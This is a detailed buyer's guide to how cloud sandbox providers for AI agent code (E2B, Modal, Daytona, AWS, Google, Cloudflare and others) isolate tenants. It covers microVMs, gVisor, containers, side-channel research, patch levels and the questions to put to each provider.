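Two sandboxes on one processor share parts of it, such as caches and the circuits that predict a program's next step. A side channel lets code in one sandbox learn about the other's data or activity from its effects on those shared parts, for example by measuring how long an operation takes. The code doesn't have to escape its sandbox, and the kernel may not detect anything unusual.

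AWS listed protection from such leaks among its aims for Firecracker. In *Microarchitectural Security of AWS Firecracker VMM for Serverless Cloud Platforms*, Weissman, Tiemann and colleagues (2023) tested how much Firecracker itself contributed to that protection. On one Intel server, they ran existing demonstration programs for several known processor flaws, including the Spectre family, both directly and inside Firecracker microVMs. They repeated the tests with various protections switched on and off.

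Firecracker itself added almost no protection against processor leaks. The protection came from the Linux kernels and from microcode, the updatable instructions inside the processor. One leak worked between microVMs but not between ordinary processes. AWS's setup advice omitted the setting that stops it, although most Linux distributions turn that setting on by default. Some Spectre leaks between microVMs persisted even with AWS's recommended protections, and one of them worked even when the two microVMs took turns on a processor core rather than using it simultaneously.

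The test conditions favored the attacker. The researchers controlled both the attacker and the victim, used victim programs built for demonstrations, and turned off the random placement of data in memory for the Spectre tests between microVMs. They also kept older microcode because an update would have disabled a processor feature that some tests needed. The results show that the boundary can leak, but not how easily a stranger could steal a particular spreadsheet from a live service.

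AWS replied that its own services were unaffected because they have additional protections. It agreed that Firecracker does not provide this kind of security on its own and planned to update its setup advice.

A protection that a provider lists as enabled may not be working. The test machine reported that a Spectre defense was on, yet the matching leak still worked. Weissman and colleagues suspected that a Linux bug, which Google had recently identified, kept the defense from taking effect.

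In *Dynamic Frequency-Based Fingerprinting Attacks against Modern Sandbox Environments*, Dipta and colleagues (2024) found that changes in processor speed can reveal information about what is running in a Firecracker microVM. Their experiments also covered Docker and gVisor.

The other mechanisms do not remove the risk either. gVisor's developers say that it does not stop Spectre-style attacks and that the host's kernel or hardware must do so. Language runtimes may be more exposed, because tenants can share a process. According to *Dynamic Process Isolation*, Cloudflare Workers made precise timing harder by advancing the clock available to programs only after a request.

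A useful answer from a provider covers whether two tenants can ever use the same core, either at once or in turns. Many processors can run two programs on one core at once, which Intel calls Hyper-Threading. For gVisor sandboxes, Google uses a Linux feature that restricts which programs may share a core at once. As of early December 2026, Google also turns Hyper-Threading off by default on Intel machines but leaves the equivalent on for AMD ones. Giving each tenant separate cores or a separate machine provides stronger isolation but costs more. For the firm's ordinary sales figures, a leaked key or a misrouted session is probably a greater danger than a shared core. Medical records or signing keys would justify asking for dedicated hardware.

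### Patches, settings and the machine underneath

Two providers can both say "microVM" truthfully and offer very different protection.

**Patch level.** A security fix helps only once the provider installs it. In May 2026, Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that arrakis, a self-hosted microVM product, had used the same version of Cloud Hypervisor for 471 days, while 12 newer versions came out. E2B's self-hosted version had kept its default Firecracker build for 399 days, and that build still lacked a fix for one of the 2026 flaws 44 days after the fix's release. E2B's hosted service may run a different version, which outsiders could not see. Daytona's default installation, which uses containers, had all the recent container fixes. A provider can document its patch level by stating its current version and how quickly it installs security fixes.

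**Configuration.** In the same month, Daytona's self-hosted software started its containers in Docker's "privileged" mode, which turns off Docker's default system-call filter and several other protections. Customers could not restore them without changing Daytona's code. Daytona's hosted service may be set up differently, so this finding may not apply to it. Still, it shows that "container" can mean anything from a carefully restricted process to one with few restrictions.

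A sandbox's host may be a physical server or a virtual machine that the provider rents. gVisor's default mode needs no virtualization features, so it runs easily on a rented virtual machine. MicroVMs on a rented virtual machine need nested virtualization, where one virtual machine runs others, and not every machine type allows it.

An attacker who escapes a sandbox into its host virtual machine still faces the cloud platform's hypervisor, so it matters which other customers share that machine. According to 2018 research cited by Anjali and colleagues, Microsoft's Azure ran several tenants' containers on one kernel, so a kernel flaw could expose one tenant to another. AWS prevented this by giving each customer separate virtual servers.

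If a provider gave the firm its own virtual machines in this way, a sandbox escape would not expose the firm to the provider's other customers. Clients A and B could still share a virtual machine, with only the sandbox's own isolation mechanism between them.

The table lists what to ask once a provider has named its mechanism. Questions about patching and processor cores apply to all four.

| Mechanism | What sandboxes on one host still share | Questions the name leaves unanswered |
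|---|---|---|
| Container | The host's entire kernel, any GPU driver, and the processor | Which system calls does the filter block? Do any containers run in privileged mode? Does each customer have a separate virtual machine? |
| gVisor | The host's kernel, through the Sentry's limited calls; any GPU driver; and the processor | Which version is running? Which host folders can the Gofer reach? Do sandboxes take turns on a GPU? |
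| MicroVM | KVM, the rest of the host's kernel beneath the device emulation, and the processor | Which software runs the microVMs, and which version? How soon do fixes arrive? Which folders or volumes cross the boundary? |
| Language runtime | Often a single process and its memory, as well as the runtime, the host's kernel and the processor | How many tenants share a process? Which functions can the code call? What surrounds the process if the runtime fails? |

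## Compare what E2B, Modal, Daytona and other specialist providers document

A buyer who understands the isolation mechanisms can look up which one each provider uses. This is easy for E2B, which uses the same mechanism for every sandbox. Modal has two, and Daytona sells several classes of sandbox with different boundaries. The firm with 40 clients uses Daytona, so a buyer also needs to know which class of sandbox it uses to tell what separates client A's code from client B's.

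### E2B puts every sandbox in a microVM

E2B runs each sandbox in its own Firecracker microVM with its own kernel, and says the isolation is at "the hypervisor boundary, not the container or process boundary". Neither its security page nor its enterprise page lists any other type of sandbox, so a programmer at the firm could not pick a weaker one by accident. Those pages list no GPUs either, and E2B bills only for processor time and memory.

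E2B says a sandbox never shares a kernel, a file system or memory with another customer's sandboxes. That statement doesn't cover processors, so a buyer would still have to ask whether customers share cores.

E2B tells enterprise buyers that Firecracker runs on KVM in Google's cloud. E2B must therefore either rent whole physical servers from Google or use nested virtualization on rented virtual machines. It doesn't specify which on either page. With nested virtualization, Google's hypervisor would still be a barrier if code escaped the Firecracker virtual machine.

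E2B also doesn't document its Firecracker version or promise how soon it installs fixes. Both would be useful to know, given the outdated build in E2B's self-hosted version. E2B will email a completed security questionnaire on request, which is probably the quickest place to look for the answers.

### Modal has two mechanisms and may choose between them

Modal's sandboxes used to run on gVisor alone, and gVisor's list of users still describes Modal's jobs that way. During 2026 Modal added a virtual machine, and its instructions changed several times in six months:

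- In June, Modal's *Product updates* announced virtual-machine sandboxes as an alpha, meaning an early test version. The June edition of Modal's *VM Sandboxes* limited them to customer accounts that Modal had approved.
- By 27 September, Modal had removed that notice, but customers still had to turn on the virtual machine through an option labeled experimental.
- On 28 September, version 1.6.0 of Modal's Python kit made it an ordinary setting, `runtime="vm"`. According to Modal's *Python SDK Release Notes* (2026), gVisor was still the default, but "the default may change in the future".
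- By early December, Modal's *Sandboxes* told customers to set the runtime themselves or "leave unset to let Modal choose for you".

In the December guide, Modal doesn't explain how it chooses a runtime when none is set. It calls gVisor suitable for most workloads, so most sandboxes with no setting probably still run on gVisor. But if the firm had told its clients in September that their code ran under gVisor, that statement could have become false for some sandboxes by December, even if the firm hadn't changed its code. Setting the runtime explicitly, even to gVisor, avoids this.

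Modal recommends the virtual machine for compatibility. It suggests using it to run Docker inside a sandbox, attach certain kinds of file system, or manage resource limits within the sandbox. Modal does not present it as the safer choice, which seems fair given how uncertain the ranking of gVisor and microVMs is. A buyer who prefers a virtual machine for security can still select it, but will find less to check. In the guide and both editions of its earlier page, Modal does not name the software that runs its virtual machines. Without the name, nobody outside Modal can look up that software's published flaws or tell whether an update is overdue.

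**GPUs.** Modal supports GPUs only with gVisor. If the firm chose the virtual machine for its data-analysis assistant and later added a forecasting feature that needs a GPU, the forecasting code would have to run behind gVisor instead, which would also expose the GPU driver to that code. The firm would then have to rewrite two rows in its description of its isolation.

**Docker inside the sandbox.** Modal's instructions show how to run Docker containers within one virtual machine, which is useful for an agent that has to build and test software. It could also tempt the firm to save money by putting several clients' containers in one sandbox. Those clients would share the sandbox's guest kernel, and Modal notes that containers on Docker's internal network can reach each other. Modal's boundary would still surround all of them, but only ordinary containers set up by the firm would separate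 the clients from each other.

**Processor and memory.** Modal lets a sandbox use more processor time and memory than the customer requested when the host has some to spare. In September, Modal listed one exception: a virtual machine gets a fixed amount of memory, 1 GiB by default. Using spare capacity is good for speed and cost, but a sandbox's performance can then depend on how busy the other sandboxes on the host are, so a customer who needs a guaranteed amount has to request it.

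### Daytona's default is a container

Daytona gives two descriptions of its sandboxes that are hard to reconcile. In the introduction to its full documentation, generated on 11 November, Daytona (2026) promises every sandbox "a dedicated kernel", but it later writes that sandboxes run as Linux containers by default. An ordinary container uses the host's kernel, so both descriptions can be true only if Daytona runs its containers inside virtual machines.

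Daytona's containers probably don't have their own kernel. On its isolation page, as it stood on 24 November, Daytona says that virtual machines have their own kernel. It says that a container has "dedicated namespaces and enforced resource limits", but doesn't mention a separate kernel. Daytona also warns that common Linux tools for counting processors and free memory show the host's values, not the sandbox's. A program inside a virtual machine would normally see only that machine's processors and memory, so the warning fits a shared kernel much better.

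Daytona's release history supports the same conclusion. Daytona (2026) already promised "a dedicated kernel" in the introduction to its open-source code on 21 May, at version 0.179.0, but it introduced separate classes of sandbox only in version 0.183.0, according to its *Sandbox classes and linked sandboxes*. Then, in an announcement that was online by July, Daytona said sandboxes "now run as microVMs rather than shared-kernel containers", which suggests that the earlier ones had shared a kernel. The "dedicated kernel" phrase looks like unrevised general product copy. Until Daytona states otherwise in writing, a buyer should assume that its default sandbox shares the host's kernel with neighboring sandboxes.

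The July announcement is also easy to misread, because it opens by saying that every Daytona sandbox "can now run" as a microVM, but a customer has to select one. As of August, Daytona's *Sandboxes* lists three standard snapshots that produce containers (`daytona-small`, `daytona-medium` and `daytona-large`) and three with `vm` in their names that produce Linux virtual machines. A customer can also build a custom snapshot and assign it to the virtual-machine class.

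A customer can also end up with a container by creating a Daytona sandbox directly from an image, which is a packaged set of files such as a standard copy of Ubuntu Linux. In August this worked only for containers, because a virtual machine had to start from an existing virtual-machine snapshot. A programmer at the firm who replaced `daytona-vm-small` with an image to get an extra Python package would have moved the client's code from a virtual machine to a container.

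#### What Daytona says about the container

Daytona says much less about how the container works than about what it achieves. It writes on its isolation page that code runs as root, the Linux administrator account, "inside the sandbox without affecting the runner" (Daytona's word for a host). This can be done in several ways, some much stronger than others, and Daytona doesn't say which it uses.

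The May 2026 version of Daytona's *Architecture* adds that each runner hosts multiple sandboxes and that each sandbox has its own Linux namespaces for processes, network, files and inter-process communication. Neither that page nor the isolation page mentions Kata Containers or Sysbox, two products that other writers have linked with Daytona. Kata runs containers inside a small virtual machine, which would make the claim of a dedicated kernel true. Sysbox prevents root in the container from being root on the host, but still uses the host's kernel.

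Daytona's hosted service may well be stricter than the self-hosted version, which uses privileged containers, but a buyer has to ask Daytona which container runtime and restrictions it uses. If the answers are vague, choosing the virtual machine makes most of these questions unnecessary.

Daytona doesn't name the software behind its virtual machines either, on the isolation page or in the July announcement. It does document differences between sandbox classes that a customer can notice. Only Linux and Windows virtual machines, not containers, can pause with their memory intact, be copied while running, or save their memory in a snapshot.

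The classes also differ in where they keep files after a sandbox stops. A stopped container's files stay on the runner until the customer archives or deletes the sandbox, whereas Daytona moves a stopped virtual machine's files to nearby storage. A stranger's code that escaped onto that runner might therefore reach a stopped container's files. The firm would be safer deleting each sandbox promptly than leaving it stopped overnight.

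#### "Dedicated" processors and GPUs

Daytona reserves processor capacity, memory and disk for each sandbox and enforces the amounts as hard limits, so one sandbox cannot use up another's share. This is a more definite promise than Modal's about neighbors slowing each other down, but it does not settle whether they can spy on each other through the processor. For containers, Daytona documents a quota on processor time in each short period. A quota equal to one core's time doesn't by itself tie the sandbox to a particular core, so two tenants could still take turns on the same one.

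Daytona's GPU sandboxes are containers too. Daytona says that an assigned GPU belongs to one sandbox at a time. By November it offered GPUs from AMD as well as NVIDIA. Exclusive use removes the danger of two sandboxes using one GPU at once, but it still leaves the driver exposed. Daytona's wording also allows a different customer to get the same GPU afterwards. Its cheaper "spot" GPU sandboxes make such handovers routine, because Daytona can end one without notice when a full-price customer needs the capacity. Daytona does not say on its isolation page whether it clears the GPU's memory between customers. A firm should find this out before putting confidential data on a GPU.

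The November documentation also lists macOS sandboxes on dedicated Apple hardware. The isolation page's list of boundaries does not include them, so a buyer would have to ask the provider how they are isolated.

### Blaxel, Northflank, Fly.io Sprites and Runloop

Blaxel makes a claim similar to E2B's, that every sandbox gets its own microVM with no shared kernel. It keeps the sandbox's main file system in memory and says that destroying the sandbox permanently wipes all data. That doesn't cover sandboxes that customers put on standby, because their state has to survive. Blaxel doesn't name its virtual-machine software on its security page.

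Northflank sells a general platform for running software, with sandboxes as one use. It says it supports Firecracker, Kata Containers and gVisor, and chooses one for each workload based on how much isolation the workload needs. According to gVisor's list of users, Northflank runs GPU workloads under gVisor where the underlying machines don't offer nested virtualization. One customer's sandboxes could therefore have different isolation boundaries in different locations, so a buyer needs to know which mechanism a specific workload gets in a specific location.

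The descriptions here of Sprites, the sandboxes of the hosting company Fly.io, and of the start-up Runloop are second-hand. They come from a 2026 comparison of 15 sandbox platforms by LogRocket, a software company with a developer blog. It lists Sprites as Firecracker microVMs and Runloop as a "dual-layer" combination of microVM and container. LogRocket's short entry doesn't specify whether each Runloop container has its own microVM, and only Runloop can confirm this. With separate microVMs, an attacker who broke out of a container would still be inside a virtual machine that serves one sandbox, but a breakout would be far more serious if many customers' containers shared a microVM.

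### Comparison tables often get the mechanism wrong

Many buyers start with a comparison table like LogRocket's because reading seven companies' documentation takes a day or two. Three such tables from 2026 conflict with each other and with what the providers document.

| | The provider's documentation | Novita AI, July | Noqta, June | LogRocket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | Firecracker microVM | Docker container | Firecracker microVM | Firecracker microVM |
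| Modal | gVisor or a virtual machine | Container | gVisor | gVisor |
| Daytona | Container by default, virtual machine if selected | Firecracker microVM | MicroVM | Docker container by default, with Kata or Sysbox as an option |
| GPUs on Daytona | Yes, in a container | No | Not listed | Yes |

Novita AI's *What Are the Best AI Sandbox Solutions?* (2026) nearly swaps the isolation methods of E2B and Daytona. It lists E2B's "Docker container isolation" as a weakness for security-sensitive work and praises Daytona for its Firecracker microVMs. Novita sells its own Firecracker-based sandbox and recommends it to teams leaving E2B, so the mistake about E2B helps Novita. But the mistake about Daytona helps a competitor, so carelessness explains the errors at least as well as bias does. Novita also writes that E2B has no bring-your-own-cloud version, but E2B lists one as available on two clouds.

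The word "Docker" may cause confusion. Several providers let customers describe a sandbox's contents with a Docker image, but the image only supplies files. A provider could use the same image to start a container, a gVisor sandbox or a microVM. Daytona's example for building a virtual-machine snapshot, for instance, starts from an ordinary Ubuntu Docker image.

*AI Agent Sandboxes* (2026), by the consultancy Noqta, describes Daytona only as "microVM". Someone who read Daytona's promise of a dedicated kernel that spring could easily have reached the same conclusion. But Noqta cites four other companies' articles and none of the providers' documentation. One of those articles is from Northflank, a competitor of the products in the table. An error in one comparison can be repeated in this way until it looks confirmed.

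LogRocket's description of Daytona is the closest to correct. Its mention of Kata and Sysbox may come from older documentation or from something Daytona told its writers, and a buyer could ask Daytona about this. Like Noqta, LogRocket lists only gVisor for Modal, which was nearly right while Modal restricted the virtual machine to approved accounts but is now out of date.

Providers' marketing can also blur the differences between types of isolation. In June, Modal put itself first on its list of the best microVM sandboxes for AI code, citing "VM and gVisor sandboxing". At that time, most customers could get only gVisor, which is not a microVM.

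These tables are still useful for finding provider names and prices. A buyer should trace each isolation mechanism they list to a dated page from the provider, and leave the entry blank if there isn't one.

### Fast starts come from more than the mechanism

LogRocket's measurements show why buyers can't infer a sandbox's isolation mechanism from its speed, as some try to do by assuming that containers start quickly and virtual machines slowly. Its testers asked each service for a new sandbox and counted it as ready only once it had executed a command. They then paused the sandbox and timed how long it took to run a command again.

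| Service | Mechanism | New sandbox | Resumed sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | Firecracker microVM | 717 ms | 662 ms |
| Daytona | Container by default | 742 ms | 1,254 ms |
| Vercel | Firecracker microVM | 1,852 ms | 3,333 ms |
| Modal | gVisor | 2,437 ms | 2,347 ms, from a snapshot |
| Blaxel | MicroVM | 2,824 ms | 1,924 ms |

E2B's microVM started 25 milliseconds sooner than Daytona's sandbox, although a microVM has to start a whole kernel and a container does not. Blaxel, which also uses microVMs, took almost four times as long as E2B. E2B and Vercel both use Firecracker, but Vercel took five times as long to resume.

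As LogRocket writes, the isolation mechanism "sets the floor" for start time, but that floor is low. If Modal's gVisor starts about as fast as Google's, in under 200 milliseconds, then more than nine-tenths of Modal's 2,437 milliseconds went to finding a host, loading files, setting up the connection and exchanging messages. A provider can shorten much of that by keeping machines ready or restoring a snapshot, whichever isolation boundary it uses.

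Measured start times also depend on the testers' distance from the data center. Daytona advertises starts in under 90 milliseconds, and Noqta gives about 150 milliseconds for E2B. LogRocket's measurements were higher by roughly 650 milliseconds for Daytona and 570 for E2B. These similar gaps suggest that network trips and setup added about the same delay to both services.

Daytona's resume time gives a small clue about which type of sandbox was tested. LogRocket attributes this time to Daytona stopping the sandbox and starting it again, which rebuilds more than resuming from a pause that preserves memory. Daytona's containers can only stop and start, while its virtual machines can pause. So the testers probably used the default container, and their 742 milliseconds may not apply to a customer who selects a virtual machine. Modal's figure may have changed, because on 28 September Modal moved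 all sandboxes to a new system for creating them.

### Record the class and the setting

When the firm fills in the mechanism row of a five-part claim, it should record the sandbox class and the date checked as well as the provider. An entry for Modal might read "virtual machine, set with `runtime="vm"`, Python SDK 1.7.0, no GPU, checked 4 December 2026". One for Daytona might read "Linux virtual machine, from the snapshot `daytona-vm-medium`", followed by the date. An entry for E2B needs no class, but it should say whether E2B or the customer hosts the service.

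The entry stays true only if the firm's program keeps using that setting. A simple precaution is to create every sandbox through one function that sets the class, refuses requests that would change it and logs it. A programmer who wants a GPU or a new image then has to change that function, and a colleague can ask how the change affects the isolation boundary.

The last table is current as of early December 2026, except where a cell has its own date. The entries in the sharing column follow from each mechanism, and the providers don't state them in full. The information on Sprites and Runloop, and Blaxel's GPU entry, come from LogRocket.

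| Provider | Default mechanism | Other options | With a GPU | What sandboxes on one host share | What to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | Firecracker microVM | None listed | None listed | KVM, the host's kernel beneath it, and the processor | Which Firecracker version is running, and how soon do fixes arrive? Do customers share a rented virtual machine? |
| Modal | Modal chooses if the customer sets nothing; gVisor on 28 September | gVisor or a virtual machine, through the `runtime` setting | gVisor only | gVisor: the host's kernel through limited calls, and any GPU driver. Virtual machine: the hypervisor. Both: the processor | How does Modal choose? Which software runs the virtual machines? |
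| Daytona | Linux container | Linux or Windows virtual machine, through the snapshot (August); macOS on Apple hardware (November) | Container with a GPU to itself | Container: apparently the host's entire kernel, and any GPU driver. Virtual machine: the hypervisor. Both: the processor | Which container runtime, with which restrictions? Which virtual-machine software? Does Daytona clear a GPU's memory between customers? |
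| Blaxel | MicroVM | None listed | None | The hypervisor and the processor | Which software runs the microVMs? What remains on standby? |
| Northflank | Varies by workload | Firecracker, Kata Containers or gVisor | gVisor where nested virtualization is unavailable | Depends on the mechanism | Which mechanism does this workload get in this location? |
| Fly.io Sprites | Firecracker microVM | Not listed | "Limited" | KVM, the host's kernel beneath it, and the processor | Does Fly.io's documentation confirm the mechanism? What does "limited" mean for GPUs? |
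| Runloop | MicroVM and container | Not listed | None | Depends on how the two layers fit together | Does each sandbox have its own microVM? |

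## Compare what the cloud platforms document

The large cloud platforms name their isolation mechanisms more readily than the specialists do, and most of them use virtual machines. A buyer can fill in the mechanism row quickly but still needs to find out what gets its own virtual machine (a user's session, a container or a whole application) and who maintains the host. AWS's three sandbox products are easy to confuse and differ mainly on these two points.

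### AWS's three microVM products

| | AgentCore Code Interpreter | Lambda MicroVMs | Nitro Sandboxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| What gets its own microVM | Apparently each session | Each sandbox the customer launches | Each pod, task or other program the customer opts in |
| How long it lives | 15 minutes by default, at most 8 hours | At most 8 hours | As long as the customer keeps the program running |
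| What persists | Ask AWS | Memory and disk, until the sandbox terminates | Whatever the customer stores outside the sandbox |
| Who operates the host | AWS | AWS | The customer, except for the hypervisor |

Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter needs the least work from the customer. An agent sends it Python, JavaScript or TypeScript code and gets back the result, so the firm with 40 clients would not have to build an image. According to BestHub's *Agentic AI Guide*, a third-party overview, it runs on microVMs, accepts files of up to 5 GB through S3 (Amazon's storage service) and times out after 15 minutes unless the customer sets a longer limit. The firm should check whether the 15 minutes include time when code is running, because if they do, a long forecast could stop before it finishes.

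AgentCore Runtime, which hosts the agent itself, is a different product from the Code Interpreter. AWS promises a separate microVM for each session of the standard Runtime. The Code Interpreter probably works the same way, but the Runtime promise is poor evidence that it does.

With Lambda MicroVMs, the customer chooses what gets a microVM. In its developer guide, AWS suggests one for each user session, job or sandbox, but the service starts one whenever the customer's program calls `run-microvm`. If the program sends two clients to the same microVM, they share everything in it.

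AWS's *Using Lambda MicroVMs as a sandbox for Claude Managed Agents* gives a worked example. When a session of Anthropic's Claude starts, Anthropic sends a notice to a web address in the customer's AWS account. A small program there verifies the notice's signature and launches one microVM for that session. Code in the microVM runs the commands and file edits that Claude requests and posts the results back to Anthropic. At the end, the customer's setup suspends or terminates the microVM.

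The firm would have to choose carefully between terminating and suspending a sandbox, because termination releases everything, while suspension keeps the memory and disk, including any spreadsheet the client uploaded. It is unclear how long a suspended sandbox can last. AWS announced a limit of eight hours of "total runtime", which might not include suspended time, but according to the Firecracker project's website, Lambda MicroVMs preserve state "for up to 8 hours". A file that a client uploads in the evening may be gone by morning, so the firm should save anything it needs elsewhere.

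Starting every sandbox from one snapshot can also expose one client's secrets to another. Suppose the firm's application creates a random encryption key when it starts. The application starts only once, before AWS takes the snapshot, so all 600 of the day's sandboxes would resume with the same key. Code in client A's sandbox could then read the key that protects client B's files. AWS warns that applications that generate unique content, open network connections or load short-lived data before the snapshot may need to use hooks, which run extra steps at set points in a sandbox's life. The firm can avoid sharing keys by creating each sandbox's key after that sandbox launches.

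In June 2026, Lambda MicroVMs ran only on Arm processors, with up to 16 virtual processors (vCPUs), 32 GB of memory and 32 GB of disk each. Compiled Python packages need an Arm version, which may rule out a few. Arm helps protect against side-channel attacks because its processors run one thread per core, as Google Cloud notes for its own machines, so two tenants cannot use the same core simultaneously. They may still use the same core at different times. AWS lets a sandbox use up to four times its baseline capacity at busy moments, presumably by sharing cores among sandboxes.

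Nitro Sandboxes run on servers that the customer already rents. In EKS, Amazon's Kubernetes service, the customer adds one line to a pod's settings (`runtimeClassName: isolated-sandbox`), and the pod starts in its own virtual machine with its own kernel. Without that line, the pod runs as an ordinary container. ECS, Amazon's other container service, does the same for tasks, its equivalent of pods. AWS also offers a confidential mode, which protects the sandbox from the customer's own administrators.

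MicroVMs on a rented server usually need nested virtualization, but Nitro Sandboxes do not. Vaughan-Nichols explains that each one runs beside the server that launched it, directly on AWS's Nitro hypervisor. Code that took over a sandbox's kernel would therefore face the same hypervisor that separates AWS's customers from each other. Mark Ryland, AWS's director of security, describes that hypervisor as software that only divides up the processor and memory. Networking and storage run on separate computers in the same enclosure. The hypervisor therefore has little code to attack, but the customer's server still supplies each sandbox's input and output, and the programs that do this could have flaws.

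InfoQ's *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Put Each EKS Pod in its Own MicroVM* (2026) calls the virtual machines Firecracker microVMs, while Vaughan-Nichols attributes the isolation to the Nitro hypervisor. AWS's *Announcements*, a list of posts on its computing blog, agrees with Vaughan-Nichols, describing the feature as bringing "the Nitro System's strong isolation" to containers. Both accounts could be right if Firecracker starts the virtual machines and Nitro keeps them apart. Until AWS confirms Firecracker's role, "virtual machine isolated by the Nitro hypervisor" is the safer entry in a five-part claim.

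### Why some Nitro Sandboxes get half the compute

InfoQ reports three limits from AWS's documentation for Nitro Sandboxes. The sandboxes cannot take control of a GPU, a server can run at most five per vCPU, and they get only half the compute on servers whose processor cores run two threads.

The last limit probably comes from AWS's precautions against side channels. When a core runs two threads, AWS counts each as a vCPU, so a server with 16 vCPUs has eight cores. AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* describes a design in which different customers' virtual servers never share a core's fastest caches or run on threads of the same core.

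Nitro Sandboxes run directly on the same hypervisor as those servers, so AWS may well apply a similar rule between sandboxes. The simplest way is to give each sandbox whole cores and leave the second thread of each core idle. The sandboxes on a 16-vCPU server could then use eight vCPUs. This is an inference, because AWS wrote the rule for virtual servers and does not mention sandboxes.

The real loss is probably less than half, since two threads on one core seldom do twice the work of one. Google also turns off the second thread on Intel machines and still charges for every vCPU, though customers can turn the thread back on. The limit should not apply to Amazon's Arm servers, which have one thread per core.

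To give each of its 40 clients one vCPU at the same time, the firm would need 40 vCPUs on Arm servers, but 80 on servers with two threads per core. The cap of five per vCPU would let it run 40 sandboxes on eight vCPUs, as long as the halving doesn't lower the cap. Each sandbox would get about a fifth of a vCPU when all were busy. The sandboxes would also take turns on the same cores, and Weissman and colleagues found a leak between Firecracker microVMs that worked even when they took turns. This risk is probably acceptable for sales figures, but a firm with more sensitive data could set a lower cap.

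### Azure uses Hyper-V, and Google offers gVisor or a microVM

Microsoft isolates Azure Container Apps dynamic sessions with its own hypervisor, Hyper-V, according to InfoQ's *AWS Launches Lambda MicroVMs for Isolated Agent and User Code Execution* (2026). They are in the same class as Lambda MicroVMs because Microsoft operates the host and the customer only calls an API. Before relying on them, the firm would need Microsoft's current documentation on how long a session lasts, what remains after it ends and whether customers share cores. InfoQ describes only dynamic sessions, so a buyer considering one of Azure's newer sandboxes needs to check that product separately.

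Google's products have confusingly similar names. GKE Sandbox is the isolation feature of Google's Kubernetes service. Agent Sandbox is an open-source Kubernetes project that creates and manages sandboxes for agents but relies on the cluster's runtime for isolation. InfoQ describes Google's version, GKE Agent Sandbox, as using gVisor.

Other clusters can run Agent Sandbox with different boundaries. The instructions in Kubernetes' *Agent Sandbox* show how to run it with Kata Containers. AWS Labs, which publishes sample projects for AWS customers, offers two templates for EKS, "standard" and "gvisor". The standard one is presumably an ordinary container, so a programmer could create something called an agent sandbox that shares the host's kernel with everything else on the machine. The Kubernetes instructions include a command that lists the runtime each pod requests, which the firm could run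 on its own cluster to check its sandboxes.

GKE Sandbox now offers microVMs, using Kata Containers and Cloud Hypervisor, as well as gVisor. According to Google Cloud, customers can choose the microVM only through its command-line tool or API, so a cluster set up through the web console gets gVisor. The microVMs also need servers that allow nested virtualization.

Choosing the microVM removes some protections that gVisor provides:

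- **Cluster metadata.** Each server can look up details such as the project's ID and the server's name and zone. Pods under gVisor cannot reach this information on the server. Pods in microVMs can, unless the customer writes a network rule to stop them.
- **Shared cores.** Google controls which programs may share a core at the same moment only for gVisor pods. If a customer turns Hyper-Threading back on, microVM pods do not get that protection.

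On the other hand, the microVM can run "privileged" containers safely, which gVisor does not support. Such a container gets administrator rights over the microVM's kernel but not over the host. The microVM therefore suits an agent that has to run Docker or change system settings. For the data-analysis assistant, which only runs Python, gVisor seems the better choice on GKE, partly because it lets the firm add a GPU later.

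Google also offers Cloud Run sandboxes, announced in July 2026, for customers who don't want a cluster. Google's statements about GKE Sandbox don't apply to Cloud Run sandboxes, so a buyer has to record their isolation mechanism separately.

### Cloudflare runs each container in its own virtual machine

Cloudflare's *Security model*, updated on 26 August 2026, states that each sandbox runs in a separate virtual machine, and lists protection from container escapes among the benefits. InfoQ's June comparison instead describes the sandboxes as using "container-based isolation". If containers were the only boundary, the sandboxes would share the host's kernel, like Daytona's default ones.

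Cloudflare's page should take precedence, because Cloudflare operates the service and the page is newer. The confusion probably comes from the name Containers, the Cloudflare service on which the sandboxes are built, as Cloudflare's *Limits* also explains. That service runs each container inside its own virtual machine. The container supplies the files and programs, and the virtual machine provides the isolation. Cloudflare might have changed the design between June and August, but the current entry for the mechanism row is "virtual machine" either way. Cloudflare does not say on its security page which hypervisor it uses, so outsiders cannot look up the hypervisor's published flaws.

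The word "session" can also mislead a buyer who compares Cloudflare with AWS. AWS gives each AgentCore Runtime session its own microVM, whereas Cloudflare sessions in the same sandbox can see each other's processes and files. A firm that moved from AWS to Cloudflare and kept giving each client its own session could remove the boundary between its clients without noticing.

Cloudflare recommends a separate sandbox for each user. In its sample code, the customer's program requests a sandbox named `user-` followed by the user's ID. Cloudflare warns that these names are not cryptographically secure. The firm would have to check each client's login before choosing the name, as it would before choosing a session ID on AgentCore.

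### Vercel and Docker

Vercel's sandboxes run on Firecracker, according to Northflank, VibeReference's *Cloud & Hosting* and LogRocket's comparison. Their agreement is some evidence, but such comparisons copy from each other, so a buyer should still ask Vercel to confirm it. VibeReference lists a maximum of eight vCPUs, with 2 GB of memory for each, and up to four public ports. Each sandbox gets two vCPUs and 4 GB by default.

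Northflank also explains why Vercel's sandboxes have no GPUs. Firecracker's developers left out GPU passthrough, which gives a virtual machine direct control of a GPU, to keep the number of devices small and give attackers less to exploit. Northflank benefits from pointing this out because it sells GPU sandboxes, but its explanation is consistent with E2B's documentation, which lists no GPUs. A buyer who needs both a GPU and a virtual machine can look for a product that uses different virtual-machine software and ask how it isolates the GPU.

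Docker Cloud Sandboxes use microVMs on infrastructure that Docker manages, according to InfoQ. Docker presents them as a continuation of its local sandboxes, with the same commands for both, but the risks differ. An escape on a laptop would expose the developer's own files, while a cloud sandbox may share a host with other customers' workloads, and the developer can't inspect or patch that host. Docker's detailed description of its local isolation is a useful basis for questions about the hosted service, but it doesn't establish how that service isolates customers. A buyer should ask whether each hosted sandbox has its own microVM, which hypervisor runs it and which company operates the physical machines.

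### In the customer's own cluster, the neighbors and duties change

If the firm with 40 clients used GKE Sandbox or Nitro Sandboxes, no other company's sandboxes would run on its servers, but the sandboxes would still have to separate its clients from each other.

The firm's own programs could be the most valuable targets on a server that runs sandboxes. If its main database ran there, code that escaped from one client's sandbox might reach the data of all 40 clients at once. A managed service would have kept that data on a different machine. The firm should reserve a group of servers for sandboxes and keep its database and passwords elsewhere. GKE lets customers run trusted programs, such as monitoring tools, outside a sandbox on the sandbox servers, but an escape would expose those programs and any passwords they hold.

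For clients who compete directly, the firm could go further and give each one its own servers. Code that escaped client A's sandbox would then reach a machine that holds only client A's data. This would leave some capacity idle, because one client rarely needs a whole server.

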